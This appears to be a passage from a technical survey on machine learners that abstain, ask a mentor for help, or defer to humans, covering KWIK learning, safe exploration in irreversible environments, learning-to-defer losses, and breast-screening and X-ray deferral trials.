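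The largest gains were on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations. One score measures an image's distance from the nearest training images in the network's internal features. Abstaining on distant images raised accuracy by a median of 32 percentage points, but the classifier answered only 37% of the images. With the network's confidence as the score, the classifier answered 85% and gained 4 points. Even with the distance score, accuracy stayed 8 points below its level at familiar locations.

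The comparison makes the distance score look better than it is, because the two classifiers answered very different numbers of images. Müller and colleagues compared another feature-based score with one based on the network's outputs across a range of cut-offs, and found similar accuracy when a similar share of images was answered. But a designer has to set the cut-off before seeing the new images, and classifiers using the feature-based scores abstained much more after the shift. The feature-based scores also had a clearer advantage when up to a quarter of the new images showed objects from none of the known classes.

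These scores measure familiarity instead of disagreement. If a network's features represent only the background, an image of a cow on sand will lie among the training images of camels in feature space, and both the network's confidence and the image's distance score will look normal.

Abstention can even hurt the cases that most need it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found on five image and text datasets that abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. In an invented example, a classifier that relies mainly on the background sees 100 water birds on land and gets 40 right. It will often have low confidence in its right answers, because the bird only narrowly outweighed the background, and high confidence in many of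 its wrong ones. If abstaining on the 50 least confident cases removes 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, accuracy on this group falls from 40% to 20%. In the study, the effect was strongest where the training data contained misleading correlations of this kind. When Jones and colleagues first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group, abstaining helped all the groups.

### When the models agree and are wrong

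Unanimity protects a learner only from errors that at least one of its candidates avoids. It does not help with the bronze camel, for example. The ordinary ImageNet classifiers that Rubinstein and colleagues trained agreed so often that a unanimity rule based on them would hardly ever abstain.

In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors this kind of agreement can hide. They trained two models to sort 82,332 records of network traffic by the severity of the threat. One combined 500 decision trees, and the other looked up the five most similar past records. Each was wrong about 19% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The two models had learned from the same 30 features of the same training records.

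When the two models disagreed, the system chose the more severe rating. Of its 17,000 errors, 57.2% occurred when the models agreed, but disagreement was still a useful warning. The models disagreed on about one record in seven, and the system rated roughly 64% of those wrongly, compared with 14% of the records where they agreed. Many of the errors under disagreement were harmless because the system had only rated a threat too high.

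In the paper, about 41% of the dangerous errors, those that rated a threat too low, initially occurred when the interpretations agreed. The share rose to 90.6% after the system corrected most of the dangerous errors under disagreement by choosing the more severe rating. The initial share is therefore a fairer measure of what a monitor based on disagreement would miss.

McDonnell and colleagues also argue that the problem of errors made where models agree grows as the models improve. When they enlarged the set of decision trees, the set's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7%, disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, and the share of errors made where the trees agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. The changes on a second dataset, about hospital readmissions, were in the same direction but tiny. Two small comparisons are weak evidence for a general trend, although the paper cites other work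 that found highly correlated errors among larger language models.

Using a more varied pair of models did not reliably reduce dangerous errors. Replacing the lookup model with a support vector machine made the errors on network traffic less correlated and reduced the dangerous ones. On the hospital data, the same replacement made the errors much more correlated, and the rate of dangerous errors rose by 3.1 percentage points. A designer therefore has to measure how often two models fail together on the specific task, which requires labelled cases like those the system will handle.

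Even when both models chose the lowest severity, the system sent the record to a human analyst if their combined probabilities left some doubt. This check applied to 6.8% of all records and, assuming the analysts judged them all correctly, caught about a quarter of the dangerous errors on which the models agreed. The other three quarters passed without a mandatory review.

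## Asking for help while acting

Once a learner is in use, it usually cannot choose its cases. They arrive one at a time, each needs a response, and a wrong response may do irreversible damage. Suppose the camel learner controls the gate between a farm and the open desert, and has to let camels out and keep cows in. If it mistakes a cow for a camel and lets it out, the cow may die of thirst before the learner receives the correct label.

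### The KWIK protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out rules for a learner that may admit ignorance but may not be wrong. A run goes as follows:

1. The learner receives a set of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and a permitted probability of failure δ.
2. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from H.
3. The adversary presents a case.
4. The learner either gives an answer, which must be within ε of the truth, or says "I don't know".
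5. If it says "I don't know", it sees the label. If it answers, it sees nothing, and a single answer outside the tolerance fails the whole run.

The last three steps then repeat. A learning method meets the standard if a run fails with probability at most δ and the learner says "I don't know" at most a fixed number of times, however long the run lasts. The protocol requires no assumptions about where the cases come from, so the guarantee holds even if the learner's own behaviour changes them. Taylor and colleagues imagined an enemy who starts disguising tanks after a classifier goes into use. That would undermine most active learning guarantees, but this one would still hold, provided the right rule is in H.

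The tolerance matters when the correct answer is a probability. If herders disagree about some kind of animal, each label is like the toss of a biased coin. To estimate the probability of "yes" to within 5 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure, Li and colleagues' method has to output "I don't know" 738 times for that kind of animal. It has to do so only once if the labels are exact.

Li and colleagues designed the protocol for agents that learn by exploring. In their example, an agent looks for the cheapest of three routes, where the cost of each road is an unknown weighted sum of three known features. The agent takes the middle route, which costs 13, and guesses weights that fit every road it has used. These weights predict a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so it keeps to the middle one and never discovers that the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner instead checks which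 costs it can deduce from those it has seen. It can't deduce the cost of one road on the top route, so it provisionally assumes that the road is free and tries it. Exploring this way is reasonable if the worst outcome is an expensive journey, but not if the road might be dangerous.

### The price of never being wrong

With a finite set of hypotheses H and exact labels, the learner can follow the unanimity rule and output "I don't know" whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree. The label it then receives rules out at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. This limit is three for the camel learner, but it needs only two labels because its hypotheses disagree on only two kinds of photograph.

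One label can rule out many hypotheses, but the learner can't count on this unless it chooses the cases. When it could choose, it needed only ten questions, roughly log₂ |H|, to find the right cut-off for "calf" among the 1,001 possible for 1,000 camels. At the gate, the camels might arrive in order of age, youngest first. If they all turn out to be calves, each label rules out only one cut-off, and the learner outputs "I don't know" 1,000 times, which is exactly |H| − 1. If the camels arrived in random order, it would output "I don't know" about 14 times.

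A KWIK learner has to admit ignorance this often mostly because it is not allowed to make mistakes. A learner that always gave the answer favoured by most of the remaining cut-offs would make at most nine mistakes, whatever the order of the examples, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of those cut-offs. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a starker example, in which the concept applies to just one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. A KWIK learner may have to see 2ⁿ − 1 strings before it is certain, whereas a learner that guesses "no" until it is proved wrong makes one mistake. Li and colleagues describe a similar gap for rules that require several features to be present together. With 40 possible features, a learner that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to admit ignorance on the order of a million times.

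Between these extremes, a learner may allow itself a few mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) cites earlier work showing that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) admissions. In the calf example, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from 1,000 to 63, and allowing two lowers it to 30.

To see how allowing one mistake can avoid so many admissions, suppose the learner guesses only when fewer than 32 of the remaining cut-offs support one of the answers, and then gives the other answer. If it is wrong, fewer than 32 cut-offs remain, and it can settle those with at most 30 admissions. In every other disputed case it says "I don't know", and the label rules out at least 32 cut-offs, which can happen at most 31 times. Zhang and Chaudhuri found the best possible strategy for any set of hypotheses.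 In each disputed case, their method calculates how many further mistakes and admissions an adversary could force after each possible response, and chooses the response with the lowest total.

Whether the learner should be allowed k mistakes in exchange for asking fewer queries depends on how much damage a single mistake could do. A few mistakes are acceptable in a spam filter, but if one mistake could be catastrophic, k has to be zero and the learner has to ask as many queries as that requires.

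### When no hypothesis is right

The protocol assumes realizability, meaning that the true concept is in H. If the labels eventually contradict every hypothesis, the learner detects that this assumption is false. The bronze camel provides no such evidence, because the learner answers "yes" and never sees the label. Li and colleagues left learning without realizability as an open problem.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied KWIK learning when even the best hypothesis may be somewhat inaccurate. They found that an efficient learner in this setting still gives an agent that explores efficiently, but learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

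Part of the difficulty is that even the best available hypothesis may be wrong. Suppose it may be off by up to 0.1, and the true value for some case is 0.5. The learner can't discard a hypothesis that predicted 0.4 or one that predicted 0.6, since either might be the best. If the two differ this much on case after case, a learner that requires agreement to within 0.05 will keep saying "I don't know" indefinitely unless it accepts less accurate answers.

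Yes-or-no concepts have the same problem when they have exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider labels that follow some hypothesis except in at most l cases. They proved that, for some finite sets of hypotheses, any learner that admits ignorance only a finite number of times can be forced into at least l mistakes. For example, suppose the learner's only hypothesis is that "camel" means the animal, and the teacher makes exceptions for a statue, a toy and a costume. The earlier labels don't show where the exceptions are, so the learner either asks about every new thing forever or gets all three wrong.

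In the MIRI talk, Taylor suggested a weaker condition than realizability, called a grain of truth. The learner's prior weights may be wrong, as long as each rule gets at least 1/k of the weight that the correct prior would give it. Taylor reported early signs that a learner that meets this condition could perform well and avoid catastrophes in some settings. The condition still fails if the learner gives no weight to the rule the teacher meant.

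Even with realizability, the guarantees cover few kinds of learner. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* considers using KWIK to predict how a person would answer questions, and collecting the person's real answer whenever the prediction might be unreliable. This is easy to picture with 100 candidate predictors, at least one of them good. But the post notes that it is hard to prove KWIK learning is possible for hypothesis sets more complicated than a small finite list or a class of linear predictors.

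### Heaven or Hell

An agent's actions also affect which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the danger with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two possible actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. If it picks the wrong action, nothing it learns afterwards can undo the choice.

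Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, or that someone periodically returns it to the starting point. Other work gives the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster. The remaining option is to give the agent a *mentor*, a human who shows it what to do when asked.

Theorists then measure the agent's *regret*, the amount by which it does worse than a standard, here the mentor. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven while the agent falls into Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. If the comparison instead started from wherever the agent had ended up, an agent in Hell would have no regret, because all its actions there are equally bad.

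### Agents that weigh several possible worlds

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy studied an agent that does not know which of a finite number of environments it is in. Some environments contain traps, which are states from which the agent can never do well. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, plans as if it were the real one, and defers to a human adviser when an action is risky. The adviser must never step into a trap and must have some chance of taking the best action, but can otherwise be mediocre. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average regret tends to zero, even measured against the best possible policy rather than the adviser's.

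An agent can outdo its adviser in this way because it learns which actions are safe from the adviser and which of those are good from its own rewards. But this requires a very restricted world. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time can ask about every state if the number of states is finite, whereas a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Updating the weights also becomes impractical when there are many possible environments.

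Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model of the world predicts. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to open an unfamiliar gate, and leaving it shut has a value of 0.5. Its three models have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and predict values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for opening the gate. The weighted average is 0.87, so an agent that decides by the average would open it. A pessimistic agent that considers just enough of the most probable models to cover 95% of the weight would also open it, since the lower of the first two predictions is 0.8. If the agent has to cover 99%, it includes the third model and leaves the gate shut.

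Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent has a model that fits everything seen so far and predicts zero reward after the event. No experience can refute this model until the event happens, so the agent avoids the event.

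The proof requires that the agent's models include the true world and these gloomy variants of it. The agent must also be able to tell the new event from familiar ones. If its models describe only the background, it can't distinguish letting out a cow on sand from letting out a camel there, which it has done many times. As Plaut and colleagues note, the reward guarantee also covers only the agent's performance from the situation it has already reached.

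### A mentor and a sense of similarity

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use models of the world. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or queries a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

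Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Total regret has to tend to zero, because a small average risk is not enough. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it queries the mentor tends to zero.

To decide when to ask, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*: an action that the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Formally, for situations x and x′, mentor policy π and payoff μ:

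| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in x′, it adds at most this much to its risk.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that similarity and a perfect mentor are not enough by themselves to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which an agent queries the mentor tends to zero, the agent's regret tends to one. This means that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly have survived.

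The construction represents each situation as a random point on a line divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, with the most risk in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries. The agent never queries in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds an average of only 1 in 40,000 to the risk, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

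The proof draws its situations at random from a fixed, uniform distribution, so the theorem does not depend on strange or hostile cases. The agent would fail even if it knew every situation in advance, because the mentor's behaviour has too many independent details to learn from so few queries.

### Mentors whose behaviour can be learned

The agent can succeed if it knows a set of possible policies that is not too complicated and includes the mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give two versions of this condition. In one, the set has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that always answers. The agent can then succeed even if an adversary chooses every situation. The dimension is nine for a cut-off among 1,000 camels, but infinite for a cut-off on a continuous scale, because another camel can always fall between two known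 ones.

The other version covers continuous cut-offs because it requires only a finite VC dimension. But the situations must be *smooth*, meaning they cannot concentrate too heavily on any small set of possibilities. The adversary can choose how likely different ages are, but cannot give the next camel the exact age that would cause the most trouble.

The agent keeps a weight for each policy and usually proposes the action of a policy picked at random according to the weights. It occasionally queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. Before acting, it looks for the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is too far from the present situation, the agent asks the mentor for help.

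The weights limit how often the agent chooses wrongly, and the distance check limits how much risk each wrong choice adds. Suppose a single number describes each situation and the agent acts for a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem allows about 100 wrong choices, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. The agent makes roughly 100,000 queries. As the run gets longer, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent queries tend to zero.

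KWIK learning forbids even one mistake, so the learner may have to admit ignorance an enormous number of times. Here mistakes are permissible because local generalization limits the harm they do. Without that assumption, any departure from the mentor could be fatal, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that the agent can't succeed in general, even with smooth situations and a finite VC dimension.

### High reward in irreversible environments

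An agent could score well in this model without doing anything useful. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can't come back from. Under the same kinds of assumptions about similarity and the set of policies, both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than the length of the run, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the agent asks for help less and less often.

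The agent uses a method much like the earlier one. In the proof, avoiding catastrophe also secures the reward because wrong actions in familiar situations only slightly change the probabilities of what happens next. Over a run of T steps, the expected total of these changes tends to zero as T grows. Even if the agent lost all its future reward, which is at most T, with each deviation, the total loss would be at most T times a quantity that tends to zero, so the loss per step also tends to zero.

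This can take a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), leaving out constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Bound on the share of a million steps with a query | Steps before the bound falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The number of queries grows like this because the agent may need a stored example near every place it visits, and a space with many dimensions has far more places. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting it with a set of recorded examples, so that the mentor does not have to supply all of them. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle in such an environment, but not that it would be practical for a person to supervise it.

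### When the meaning changes between situations

Local generalization is the assumption most likely to fail when a concept changes meaning. For example, one patient whose heart has stopped may be lying in the street, while another is on an operating table in the middle of a transplant. If an agent describes patients only by pulse, breathing and temperature, the two may be almost identical. The agent would then find a similar stored case and act without asking, but declaring the second patient dead would be a disaster.

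Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder example, in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a reliable measure of the distance between situations, not the description itself. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it works only if the distance measure reflects the distinction that the training examples left ambiguous. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

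The theorems also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and that this policy is in the set the agent considers. A concept that means different things in different places can still meet both conditions, because a single policy can treat the street and the operating table differently. But if people revise a concept over time, as they did with death, the first condition fails because the agent keeps using demonstrations from before the change.

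Low regret does not help when a case is new to both the agent and the mentor, because an agent that copies the mentor's disastrous choice has zero regret. For high-stakes uses, Plaut, Zhu and Russell want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all if no such mentor exists.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh et al., 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the right instead of getting the coin. The agent could ask a supervisor for help, and the paper compared several ways of deciding when it should ask. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance. But when the decision depended on the network's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent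 the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place gave the agent no reason to ask. An agent in CoinRun can often turn back for a coin it has missed, but asking for help after an irreversible mistake would be useless.

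## Handing the decision to a human

Handing a case to a person only helps if the person is more likely than the learner to get it right, but an agent that asks a mentor for help usually assumes the mentor is reliable. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a system to judge whether the machine or the person is more likely to be right. The system has a classifier, which produces an answer, and a *rejector*, which decides whether to use that answer or leave the decision to the person.

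### The deferral loss

If the classifier answers, the system pays 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. If the system defers, it pays 1 when the person is wrong, plus a cost c for the person's time in either case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss as an average over cases:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c) ]

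Here x is the case, y is the correct answer, h(x) is the classifier's answer and m is the person's answer. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it isn't.

Because the loss is an average, the best system can minimise it one case at a time. Let p be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right, and q the probability that the person's is. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and deferring has one of 1 − q + c, so the system should defer when:

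q − c > p

This becomes Chow's rule when the person is never wrong, since q is then 1. If the person can make mistakes, the learner's confidence alone is not enough to decide whether to defer. The table gives two invented examples with c = 0.02.

| Photograph | Learner right (p) | Person right (q) | Loss if the learner answers | Loss if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal at night | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
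| Young camel beside a cow | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The learner should answer on the blurred photograph even though it is unsure, because the person would do worse on it. It should defer to the person on the young camel even though it is 90% sure. A system that deferred whenever its confidence was below 80% would get both decisions wrong.

The person may also know things the learner doesn't. For example, a radiologist can read a patient's medical records, which privacy rules may keep from the model.

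The rule cannot correct an overconfident learner. If a network is 99% sure that a cow on sand is a "camel", it answers wrongly instead of deferring, even to a person who is right 99.9% of the time, because its p of 0.99 is higher than q − c, which is 0.979. A learner that keeps all four interpretations has a p of at most 0.6 for camels on grass and cows on sand, so it defers on both to anyone who is right more than 62% of the time.

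### Why the loss is hard to train on

The deferral loss counts errors, so most small changes to a neural network's weights leave the loss unchanged, and a few make it jump. The loss therefore has no useful gradient for training the network.

One way around this is to train the parts separately. The designer trains the classifier as if there were no human, trains another model to predict when the person is right, and compares the two confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this can make poor use of a simple classifier. In their illustration, the person gets every case in the larger of two groups right. The classifier can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line, and the line with the lowest average error fits neither group. If the parts are trained together, the classifier can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one. In 200 similar simulated problems,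 joint training improved the system's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

The advantage of joint training shrinks as classifiers become more flexible. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, proved that, for well-chosen families of models, training the classifier and rejector separately increases error by at most the VC dimension of the rejectors divided by that of the classifiers. Separate training should therefore add little error when a large network is paired with a simple rejector.

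Joint training is also computationally hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, considered problems where some straight-line classifier and straight-line rejector together make no errors. A computer can quickly find an error-free line when there is no deferral, but no fast algorithm can guarantee a classifier and rejector that together do noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Their proof uses a person who always answers "no", so the system answers "yes" only where the classifier does and the rejector keeps the case. That region is the overlap of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard to learn.

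### Surrogate losses and their guarantees

Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute whose minimum should give the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network turns its scores into shares s that add up to 1, and its loss on each case is:

−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer

The first term rewards a large share for the correct answer, and the second rewards a large share for deferring, but only if the person was right. At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share for deferring is q / (1 + q). Picking the largest share then gives the ideal decision for c = 0. For the blurred photograph, the shares are 0.39 and 0.26 for the two answers and 0.35 for deferring, so the network answers. For the young camel, they are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, so it defers.

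A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the ideal system. In practice, using a consistent surrogate does no harm if the network is flexible enough, has plenty of data and trains successfully. It may still do harm if the models are restricted to a limited family, such as straight lines.

*Realizable consistency* covers restricted families in one situation. If some system in the family makes no errors, minimising the surrogate within that family finds an error-free system. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the 2020 loss lacks this property, because it penalises the classifier for not fitting the correct answer even when the system defers to a person who gets the case right. They proposed another loss:

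−2 log( s_y + 1{m = y} · s_defer )

The new loss is zero if the whole share goes to the correct answer, to a person who is right, or to any mixture of the two. On simulated data with an error-free linear solution, the new loss and a slower method that searches for the exact minimum both came close to zero error, but every earlier method failed to. On noisier data, where the best achievable error was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real datasets, the new loss was only competitive with the best earlier method for each.

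Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it was in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. They also found losses with both properties that allow for a general cost of deferring, such as the human's error plus c. Some of their results are *H-consistency bounds*, which apply even when training only comes close to the surrogate's minimum, as it usually does in practice. These bounds limit how far the system can be from the best in its family, with a correction that depends on the family.

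These guarantees apply only to average loss on cases from the training distribution, so a system can satisfy all of them and still defer badly when the distribution shifts.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the system subtracts each expert's cost from that expert's chance of being right and compares the highest result with p. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the three guarantees to this setting. However, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that training can go badly even with losses that have such guarantees.

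The simplest extension of the 2020 loss adds a term for every expert who is right. If six of eight experts are right about a photograph, that photograph counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Photographs that most experts get right tend to be easy, so the network concentrates on cases where the choice of who decides matters least. Another loss avoids this by rewarding only the correct expert with the highest score, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts. In a simulation with a rare specialist, a network trained this way never chose the specialist on cases that another expert also got right.

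Montreuil and colleagues instead give the classifier and each expert separate outputs, so that the network estimates p and every q independently. With 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped, their system classified 91.9% of images correctly, compared with 90.8% for a classifier that never deferred. A system trained with the 2025 loss scored 70.3%, and its classifier was right only 10.5% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes. All the methods had the same training budget, which may have suited some of them badly, but the failure shows that a guarantee about a loss's minimum is weak evidence that training will reach it.

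### Evidence from medicine

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a preprint of a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) tested deferral on real clinical records. Its system, CoDoC, works with a diagnostic AI that can't be retrained. It uses only the AI's confidence score for each image. It estimates from past cases with known outcomes how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, and smooths the estimates because cancers are rare. It then defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better.

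The table shows sensitivity, the share of cancers found, followed by specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Breast screening data | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, two readers and arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US, first dataset, one reader | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| US, second dataset, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

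In the UK data, CoDoC also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

They also tested five commercial systems for detecting signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CoDoC improved on both the AI and the clinicians for three of them. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A score can only guide deferral if it separates the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) showed in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* that better information can help. When they added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to a deferral system for detecting fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with no loss of accuracy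 on their measure.

A person who is less accurate than the AI on average can still improve the results. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) describes a test on X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The AI alone was right 84.7% of the time and physicians alone 80.8%. When the AI read each image first and deferred to a physician if unsure, accuracy was 86.9%. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap, so the gain over the AI alone may be smaller than it looks.

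All these studies used existing images, and Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's medical settings as hypothetical. A trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues came closer to real use. Between March 2022 and January 2024, they screened 31,301 women and evaluated every mammogram in two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract that France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. For chest X-rays, the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) found that AI systems could clear an average of 42.3% of images without a radiologist, and 54.8% in one set of more than half a million real cases.

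In the mammography trial, the AI's risk rating determined who read each image. The trial shows that an AI can take over many easy cases, but it does not test the rule q − c > p, because the system did not estimate how accurate the radiologists would be.

An even larger trial, of 105,915 women in Sweden, tested a different arrangement, in which the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never made the final decision.

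Good average results can also hide harm to particular groups. Mozannar and Sontag simulated deferral in hate speech detection and measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated person. When they trained the parts separately and let the more confident one decide, the gap rose to 0.45.

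### Estimating human accuracy from few records

To estimate q, a system needs cases with both the person's answer and the correct one. Such records are scarce even for familiar problems. CoDoC learned its UK deferral rule from 12,169 screenings, but only 243 of the women screened had cancer, so it could learn how often clinicians miss cancers from only those 243 cases.

A deferral system can be trained with few human answers if a model predicts the person's errors on the other examples. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag had a simulated person's answers for only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict the person's errors, used it to fill in the missing records for 50,000 more images, and trained the deferral system on all of them. The system reached 96.3% accuracy. The method that compares separate confidence scores reached 95.1%, no better than the simulated person's 95.2%.

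Charusaie and colleagues go further and choose which cases to show the person. Their method, Disagreement on Disagreements, keeps a set of candidate models of where the person errs:

1. It finds cases on which the candidates disagree about whether the person will be right.
2. It asks the person about some of them and compares the replies with the correct answers.
3. It discards every candidate that predicted wrongly, and repeats.
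4. It uses a surviving candidate to fill in the missing records and trains the deferral system on the result.

This method applies the disagreement-based active learning of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner to the person's mistakes instead of the concept. For an error of at most ε, the bound on the number of human answers needed grows roughly as log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε)/ε² for randomly chosen cases. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the bound by about 1.5 instead of 150. The result assumes that one candidate describes the person's errors exactly and that some deferral system makes no errors. Charusaie and colleagues tested the method only on an artificial problem with a single feature.

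Later methods can learn from incomplete records. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) deals with groups of experts who have each supplied few examples. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that also chooses what information to give the expert, such as a patient's earlier scans. Because few records show how an expert performs with every possible kind of information, the system first learns how often one fixed expert errs, then how each other choice performs when that expert is right and when they are wrong. Records without the extra information still improve the estimate, but the fixed expert's result must be available for each one.

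### When human accuracy changes

Even a good estimate of q can go out of date. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system accounts for the time and whether the person's recent decisions were right. They tested it on images with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, and it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary deferral. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

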